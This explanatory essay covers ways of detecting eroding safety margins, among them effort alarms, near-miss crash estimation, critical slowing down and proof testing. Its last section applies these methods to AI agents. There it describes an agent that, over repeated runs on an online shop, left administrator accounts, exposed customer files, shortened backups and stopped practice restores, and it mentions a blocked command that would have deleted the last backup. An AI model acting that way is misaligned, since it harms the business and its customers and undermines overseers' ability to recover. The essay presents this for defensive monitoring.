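Integral feedback can hide a shrinking margin from the reading it controls, so the tracking error can stay the same until just before the controller runs out of range.

Counting losses helps little, because the events that trigger them are rare. Suppose a fleet drives 250,000 km a year and its crash rate triples from one to three per million km. The chance of a crash-free year falls only from 78% to 47%, so a year without a crash is weak evidence that the rate hasn't changed.

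Some changes, such as adding retries to a computer service, even improve the figures while they use up margin.

### Control effort and remaining reserve

An effort alarm needs the controller's output and the most it can currently deliver. On the 747, the output was the angle of the control wheel, and for a preterm baby it is the oxygen fraction. An alarm at a fixed level, such as 80% effort, is easy to build but ignores a lasting jump from 40% to 70%. A cumulative-sum alarm notices smaller changes by adding up the excess over many readings:

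new total = old total + reading − normal effort − slack,

with the total reset to zero whenever it would become negative. The slack is a small allowance that stops ordinary variation from accumulating. The alarm sounds when the total passes a threshold.

If normal effort is 40%, the slack is 2.5 and the threshold is 25, a sustained rise in effort to 50% adds 7.5 to the total at each reading. The total goes from 7.5 to 15, 22.5 and 30, and the alarm sounds at the fourth reading.

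The cumulative-sum alarm also works when effort rises gradually. Suppose effort climbs from 40% by one point a minute, with one reading a minute, and the controller saturates after an hour. If harm begins five minutes later and a repair takes 30 minutes, someone must start the repair by minute 35. The alarm sounds at minute 10, when effort is 50%. An alarm set at 80% would sound at minute 40, which is too late. Operators can also divide the remaining reserve by its rate of loss to estimate the time until saturation, then compare that with the repair time. At minute 10, the reserve is 50 points and shrinks by one point a minute, so 50 minutes remain.

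The drawback is false alarms, and their number depends on how much the readings normally vary. The table is based on the assumption that the readings follow a bell curve around 40% and that each is independent of the last.

| Standard deviation of readings | Threshold | Average readings between false alarms | Average readings to notice a rise to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 25 | About 930 | 4 |
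| 5 points | 40 | About 19,000 | 6 |
| 10 points | 25 | About 27 | 4 |

At one reading a minute, 930 readings take less than 16 hours. A control room with 100 such controllers would get a false alarm about every nine minutes, and its staff would soon ignore them. Raising the threshold to 40 makes false alarms about 20 times rarer and delays detection by only two readings. Real readings are rarely independent, though. A cold morning, for example, raises a heater's effort for hours, which can set off the alarm when nothing is wrong. Engineers therefore have to either allow for known causes, such as the weather, or test the settings on old records.

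The alarm can fail to go off if software keeps updating the "normal" value. Suppose the software uses the average of the last 50 readings, and effort rises by 0.05 points per reading. Each new reading is then only about 1.3 points above the average, which is less than the slack, so the total stays near zero while effort climbs from 40% to 100% over 1,200 readings. Engineers should set the normal value from a period when they knew the system was healthy, and should change it only on purpose.

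The limit can change too. A 2 kW heater delivering 0.8 kW seems to be at 40% effort, but if part of its element has burnt out and it can now deliver at most 1.5 kW, it is really at 53%. Engineers can also watch the wrong limit. At GitHub, the autoscaling policy did not track the helper program that ran out of capacity.

Some latent hazard states require hardly any effort. In the two-car example, an effort alarm would stay silent until the lead car braked.

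### Counting near misses

Traffic researchers look for moments when road users nearly collide. They measure positions and speeds with roadside cameras, laser scanners or a car's own sensors. A common measure is time to collision, the gap between two road users divided by the speed at which it is closing. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (Salah, Li and Wang, 2026) gives 1.5 s as a common threshold for a dangerous encounter.

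Time to collision leaves out how hard the driver would have to brake. The brake threat number corrects this by dividing the braking needed to avoid a collision by the braking available. When the car ahead holds a steady speed, the braking needed is the closing speed squared, divided by twice the gap. The table assumes the rear car can brake at 8 m/s².

| Gap | Closing speed | Time to collision | Braking needed | Brake threat number |
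|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 m | 0 m/s | None | 0 m/s² | 0 |
| 10 m | 10 m/s | 1 s | 5 m/s² | 0.63 |
| 20 m | 20 m/s | 1 s | 10 m/s² | 1.25 |

Both closing cars are one second from a collision, but only the car with the 10 m gap can still avoid it by braking. A brake threat number of 1 therefore marks an edge of the recoverable set, at least for a driver who brakes at once. Åsljung (2022) found that measures like the brake threat number gave more credible crash estimates than measures of closeness to the collision itself (*On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles*, thesis, Chalmers University of Technology).

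Salah and colleagues reviewed 56 sources and concluded that no single measure is valid for every type of traffic encounter. The usual time to collision treats both vehicles as points on one line. This suits a car following another, but in critical encounters it can be off by about 20% compared with a two-dimensional calculation. At crossings, researchers often measure the time between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it. They know this value only after the encounter, so they can use it to identify a dangerous junction but not to warn anyone of that encounter.

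### From near misses to a crash rate

Extreme value theory estimates how often crashes should occur from the spread of near misses. Analysts keep only the encounters below a threshold and fit a curve to how far below it they fall. For time to collision, where a crash corresponds to zero, the estimated share of near misses that would be crashes is

(1 + ξu/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here u is the threshold in seconds, σ describes the typical spread below it, and ξ describes how quickly extreme cases become rare. If ξ is negative, the curve has an end point. If that end point comes before zero seconds, the model's crash probability is zero. Multiplying the share by the number of near misses in a year gives a yearly crash rate.

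Small changes in ξ matter a great deal. The table uses 1,000 near misses a year, a threshold of 1.5 s and σ = 0.4 s.

| ξ | Predicted crashes per year |
|---|---|
| −0.15 | 4.0 |
| −0.20 | 1.0 |
| −0.25 | 0.015 |
| −0.27 | 0 |

Analysts need many near misses to estimate collisions, or their estimate may be wrong by a factor of hundreds. *The extreme value theory approach to safety estimation* (Songchitruksa and Tarko, 2006) estimated right-angle collisions at signal-controlled junctions from eight hours of observation. At 7 of 12 sites, the estimate fell within the 95% interval calculated from past crashes. A simulation suggested that three to six weeks of observation, much longer than the eight hours used, would be as precise as four years of crash records.

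Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, simulated one hour of traffic five times at each of five junctions in Leeds, using a model trained on real driving. When they estimated crash frequency from each run and averaged the five estimates, the result was inside the 95% interval at all five junctions. Pooling the near misses from all runs and fitting one curve gave a slightly smaller average error, but the result was inside the interval at only three junctions.

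These intervals are wide, so a prediction can easily fall inside one. Three crashes in three years, for example, are compatible with anything from 0.2 to 2.9 a year. At one of the two junctions where the pooled estimates fell outside the interval, the fitted curve ended at a time to collision of about 0.2 s, so the model predicted no crashes, but two had occurred in three years. A conventional traffic model with default settings gave no useful predictions anywhere. Counting the simulated crashes directly gave even worse results, predicting more than 47,000 a year at a junction that had fewer than three.

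Evidence from real driving is encouraging but incomplete. In *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory*, Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson (2017) estimated collision frequency from near-collisions over 250,000 km of human driving and judged the estimates reasonable when compared with statistics on rear-end crashes. But the estimates depended on how they fitted the curve. When they used only the most extreme events, the drivers appeared much safer than average, which Åsljung attributes to their being trained test drivers. In *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis*, Wu, Rahrovani and colleagues (2026) used field data from Volvo cars to estimate the time between failures, with confidence intervals. These intervals describe the uncertainty in the fit but do not show whether the extrapolation to crashes is right.

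Extrapolating from near misses to crashes can fail if the two have different causes. In *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies*, Jonasson and Rootzen (2014) found a severe discrepancy between near-crashes and actual rear-end crashes in the 100-car study, which recorded everyday driving. They warn that the way researchers select near-crashes can bias the results. Attention could also explain part of such a gap, since a distracted driver crashes where an alert one would have had a near miss. The model may also fit the extreme cases badly. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024), which used sensor data from Waymo's automated cars, predicted more of the most severe near misses than the data contained and fewer of the milder ones. It had no crash records for comparison.

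Morando (2025), in *Extreme value analysis for safety benefit estimation of adaptive cruise control (ACC)*, applied the method to cars following one another on a test track. In normal following, a rear-end crash with ACC was extremely unlikely, though more likely than with the human drivers, who drove cautiously. This is consistent with the two-car calculation, because a lead car braking to a standstill at 8 m/s² is not normal following. Near misses reveal a thin margin only if the data include milder versions of the trigger.

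Near-miss counts can be a very poor guide to rare hazards, such as a stationary car in the path of Ford's adaptive cruise control. In moving traffic, the system brakes smoothly and produces few near misses. A stopped car on a motorway is rare, and at high speed the system is designed not to respond to it, so a long record with hardly any near misses would provide almost no evidence about that hazard. An attentive driver who swerved in time would leave a near miss in the data, but a fleet might record very few of these before its first fatal crash.

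Åsljung also proposes monitoring a whole fleet of automated vehicles in this way and withdrawing a function when its estimated crash rate is too high. In simulation, the monitor stopped unsafe functions much sooner than counting crashes did.

### Slow recovery from small disturbances

A system close to a tipping point often takes longer to recover from a small push. Researchers call this critical slowing down, and in principle they can detect it in a long record of one measurement without a detailed model of the system.

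Let x be the distance from the normal state and r the rate of recovery, so that

dx/dt = −r·x + random disturbances.

After a single disturbance, x decays as e^(−rt). As r falls towards zero, disturbances last longer and their effects add together. The variance of x is proportional to 1/r, and the correlation between readings a time Δ apart is e^(−rΔ).

| Recovery rate r, per hour | Time for a push to fall to 37% | Variance, relative to the first row | Correlation between hourly readings |
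|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 hour | 1 | 0.37 |
| 0.25 | 4 hours | 4 | 0.78 |
| 0.1 | 10 hours | 10 | 0.90 |

Analysts calculate the variance and correlation over a moving or growing stretch of the record and test whether they keep rising. A rise suggests that the system is losing its ability to recover, but it doesn't show when the system will fail or how much margin remains in useful units.

Early warning signals are clearest where people control the conditions. *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals* (2021) studied a laboratory device in which heat can suddenly drive strong sound waves. When the settings stayed constant and no transition followed, the indicators gave no false warnings. When the settings changed, faster changes left less warning time. The review *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* reports that Carpenter and colleagues gradually increased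 the pressure from predatory fish in a Wisconsin lake, and that both variance and correlation rose as the ecosystem approached its shift.

The method has a weaker record outside experiments. Theory supports it more strongly for lakes than for any other ecosystem, but *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) found it of limited use there. In medicine, *No evidence for critical slowing down prior to human epileptic seizures* (2019) reports a negative result.

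The theory covers only some kinds of collapse. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), in *Early warning signals*, point out that some systems shift abruptly without first slowing down, and that slowing down does not always lead to a shift. Titus and Gelbaum (2019), in *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching*, describe systems in which the range of states that lead back to normal narrows while the pull towards normal gets stronger. In these systems, variance and correlation fall before the shift instead of rising, so an analyst who did not know which kind of system they were monitoring could take the fall as a sign of improvement.

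Studying only systems that collapsed makes early warning indicators look better than they are. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) simulated systems that had shifted purely by chance, with no approaching tipping point to detect. Common indicators still gave an elevated rate of false positives.

Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* by comparing honey bee colonies that collapsed with colonies that survived. They recorded the temperature inside ten hives in northern Italy every 20 minutes. Five colonies were infested with mites and eventually collapsed, while the other five were treated and stayed nearly free of mites. A score of 0.5 means an indicator separates the two groups no better than chance.

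| Indicator | Daily averages | Readings every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Rising correlation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling average temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Variance and correlation often rose before a collapse, but they also rose in colonies that survived. A falling average was the best indicator of collapse, though ten hives are too few to establish its score of 0.66. In the researchers' simulations, the slowing-down indicators took about 1,600 days to become statistically significant, while a mite infestation can destroy a colony within one or two years. One-year records gave no lasting signal.

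Bees keep their hive near 35 °C in summer. In four of the hives that Proverbio and colleagues studied, the temperature stayed stable between August and October while the colony shrank. The researchers conclude that temperature is too imprecise a guide to a colony's strength. They did not test whether the bees' regulation hides the decline, but the equation for x shows how a controller could hide such a decline.

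A controller that pushes back in proportion to x, with a gain K of 10 per hour, raises the recovery rate from r to r + K. If r falls from 1 to 0.25, this combined rate falls only from 11 to 10.25. Variance then rises by 7%, instead of quadrupling as it would without the controller.

The controller can even stabilise a system that would be unstable without it. If r falls to −5, for example, the controlled system still recovers at 5 per hour, and its variance is only 2.2 times the original value. If the controller then disconnects, a small deviation grows almost 150-fold within an hour.

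An effort alarm does not solve this problem, because the effort here is K times x. It varies in proportion to the reading, with no lasting rise for a cumulative sum to detect. An engineer who knows the gain K could subtract it from the total recovery rate, but would have to measure that rate precisely enough to distinguish 11 from 10.25. It may be easier to reduce the gain briefly under safe conditions, give the system a small push and measure how it recovers.

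### Testing the response on purpose

A backup can fail months before anyone notices, because nobody needs it until the trigger occurs. A proof test operates the backup at regular intervals to reveal such failures.

Suppose a backup has undetected failures at a rate λ of 10⁻⁵ per hour, and staff test it every T hours and repair it at once if it has failed. Just after a test, the chance that it is dead is zero, and by the next test it has grown to about λT. The average unavailability is therefore about

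λT/2.

With yearly tests, T is 8,760 hours and the backup is unavailable 4.4% of the time. With monthly tests, the figure is 0.37%.

More frequent testing helps only up to a point. If each test takes the backup out of service for an hour, monthly tests make it unavailable for another 0.14% of the time, for a total of about 0.5%. Weekly tests reduce the time lost to undetected failures to 0.08%, but the tests themselves take up 0.6%, so the total is higher. In this example, the best interval is about 19 days.

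A test that misses some failures is a bigger problem. For example, starting an emergency generator without connecting any load tests the engine but not the switch that transfers the load. Suppose monthly tests can detect 90% of failures, and the other 10% remain until staff replace the backup after ten years. Those hidden failures alone make the backup unavailable 4.4% of the time on average, the same as if staff tested for every failure but only once a year.

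Proof tests can detect a failed backup but not a wrongly chosen limit, because they only compare a device with its specification. The EMB-120's stall warning would have passed a test at the angle it was set for, although an iced wing could stall before reaching that angle. A 2008 cooling accident at CERN's Large Hadron Collider exposed an error of this kind. Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, reports that the flow of escaping helium substantially exceeded the worst credible case in an earlier risk analysis. A test based on that case could have shown only that the equipment could cope with a smaller accident.

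Fault injection can reveal a wrong limit because it tests the whole system's response. Engineers cause a disturbance, such as shutting down a server or slowing a database, and record whether the system recovers and how long it takes. They can find the edge of the recoverable set by increasing the disturbance in steps. A single recovery shows little about disturbances other than the one they tried. When Huang and colleagues slowed down a database, it recovered from nine seconds of disturbance but not from ten.

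A test's result also depends on the load at the time. The same database recovered from the ten-second disturbance when its load was lighter. A company that injects faults only at night, when an outage would hurt fewer customers, may be testing the service when its margin is largest. Testing at peak load gives better evidence but risks causing an outage. Engineers can limit that risk by starting with a small disturbance, exposing only some customers and preparing to shed load. They can use a queue model to choose a starting point.

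Drills can test people who serve as backups. Staff who know that a drill is coming will probably respond faster than they would in a real emergency, so unannounced drills give a better estimate of how they would perform. Even after 30 successful drills in a row, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is almost 10%. Some backups are too dangerous to test in normal use. For example, researchers can't safely put a stopped car in front of ordinary drivers on a motorway to see whether they notice it, so they use simulators and test tracks, where drivers may behave differently.

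### Periodic inventories for AI agents

Companies can apply these methods to AI agents, but they first have to record what the agents leave behind. This requires an inventory of the permissions, code and backups that determine how well the company could recover, because a test suite only checks what the software does. An inventory of the online shop with the full disk would have shown the following.

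| Item | At the start | After run 4 | After run 7 | After run 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator accounts left from finished tasks | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lines of script that no employee has read | 0 | 0 | 300 | 700 |
| Links to customer files without a password | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Age of the oldest backup copy | 30 days | 14 days | 7 days | 3 days |
| Margin for damage that staff notice after five days | 25 days | 9 days | 2 days | −2 days |
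| Monthly practice restore | Running | Running | Running | Stopped |

An alarm set to sound when the margin fell below five days would have gone off after run 7, while the shop could still recover. Staff should compare each inventory with a fixed requirement instead of the previous inventory, or a series of modest cuts will look acceptable. They should also schedule this comparison by the number of changes rather than by date, because an agent might complete all ten runs in an afternoon, between two monthly inspections.

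To check the backup entry, staff have to restore the data to a separate machine and confirm that the orders are there, because a file with the right date may be empty or corrupt. After run 10 stopped the practice restores, T in the formula for unavailability would have kept growing, and so would the chance that the copies were useless.

The agent should not be the only one to compile the inventory, because it might overlook the same things it overlooked when it made the changes. Similarly, the ATLAS particle detector at CERN has a redundant safety system that can act independently of its routine controls, according to Sakharov.

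Effort is harder to define for an agent than for a heater. A company could track the time, computing cost and number of attempts that similar tickets require. A steady rise might mean that the code is becoming tangled. But if the company installs a better model, these figures may fall while the code keeps getting worse, just as a stronger controller hides a worsening disturbance. The company could also occasionally ask an employee to make a small repair without the agent and record how long it takes. That would measure how well employees could repair the code if the agent were unavailable or had caused the problem.

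Near misses include a blocked command that would have deleted the last good backup and an insecure change that a reviewer caught just before release. The number recorded depends on how carefully people look, so a fall may mean that agents are safer or that reviewers are less attentive. To tell the difference, a company can plant changes with known security holes among those awaiting review. If reviewers catch 40 of 50, their true detection rate is probably between 67% and 89%. Someone must keep a list of the planted changes and remove any that reviewers miss.

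A robot that learns from experience may adapt to a worn joint and keep working while the joint gets worse. In *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, learning from operation without concealing hardware drift is a separate task. A periodic test with a fixed control program could reveal the wear that the learned program compensates for.

Researchers studying how software agents change a system over time have barely begun to test such warnings. SlopCodeBench comes close to measuring drift because it tracks the quality of an agent's code from stage to stage, but it did not test whether tangled code leads to longer outages. Carlucci and colleagues analysed how safeguards could weaken together, but did not follow any company's agents over time. Neither study shows how many dangerous changes an inventory would catch or how many false alarms it would cause.

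To validate the inventory usefully, researchers would need to record the same items at many companies every month, before anyone knew which companies would have a serious incident. They would have to include companies where nothing went wrong, since leftover accounts and unread code may be just as common there. Until such results exist, a company can justify the inventory by its low cost and by the hazards it finds directly, such as an open link to customer files, but has much less basis for using an overall "drift score" to predict incidents.
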